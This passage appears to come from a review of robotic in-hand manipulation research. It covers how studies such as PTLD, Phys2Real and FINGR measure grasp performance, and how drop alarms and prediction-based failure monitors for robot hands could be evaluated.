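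Most of these studies measure how well the hand performs. *PTLD* (2026) uses the time until the object falls as one measure in simulation, and also compares two policies on a real hand. In one comparison, the policy that relied only on proprioception dropped the object after 13 seconds. The policy with touch sensing loosened its grip when the object rose too high, let it settle and kept rotating it for more than 220 seconds. The 13-second run would be useful for testing how long before a drop an alarm sounds, because the time of the drop is known, but an alarm would have to run alongside the policy. *Phys2Real* (2025) uses a weight to shift the centre of mass of a real T-shaped block and estimates physical parameters during pushing, but it evaluates the system by the block's final distance from its goal.

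In *Non-Parametric Self-Identification and Model Predictive Control of Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2023), the hand makes a few exploratory movements and refits its local model when the model's predictions differ too much from the observed movement. Because the model is fitted to the hand's own movements, this trigger detects departures from recent behavior, which a new object or a shifted grasp can cause. To evaluate the trigger as a detector, one would also have to count how often it activates when neither the object nor the grasp has changed.

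In the latest cube-turning results, hardware performance has moved well ahead of this kind of measurement. In *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a real robot hand attempted 300 quarter turns of the layers of a small 2×2×2 cube, completed 99.0 percent of them and never dropped the cube. The policy learned from demonstrations on the real robot, so it has no simulation-to-reality gap of the kind that Akkaya and colleagues faced. In training, it also learned to predict how contact forces, joint angles and the turning layer would change over the next tenth of a second to one second. The researchers discard these predictions when the robot runs. Keeping them would let a monitor compare each prediction with what the sensors then measure.
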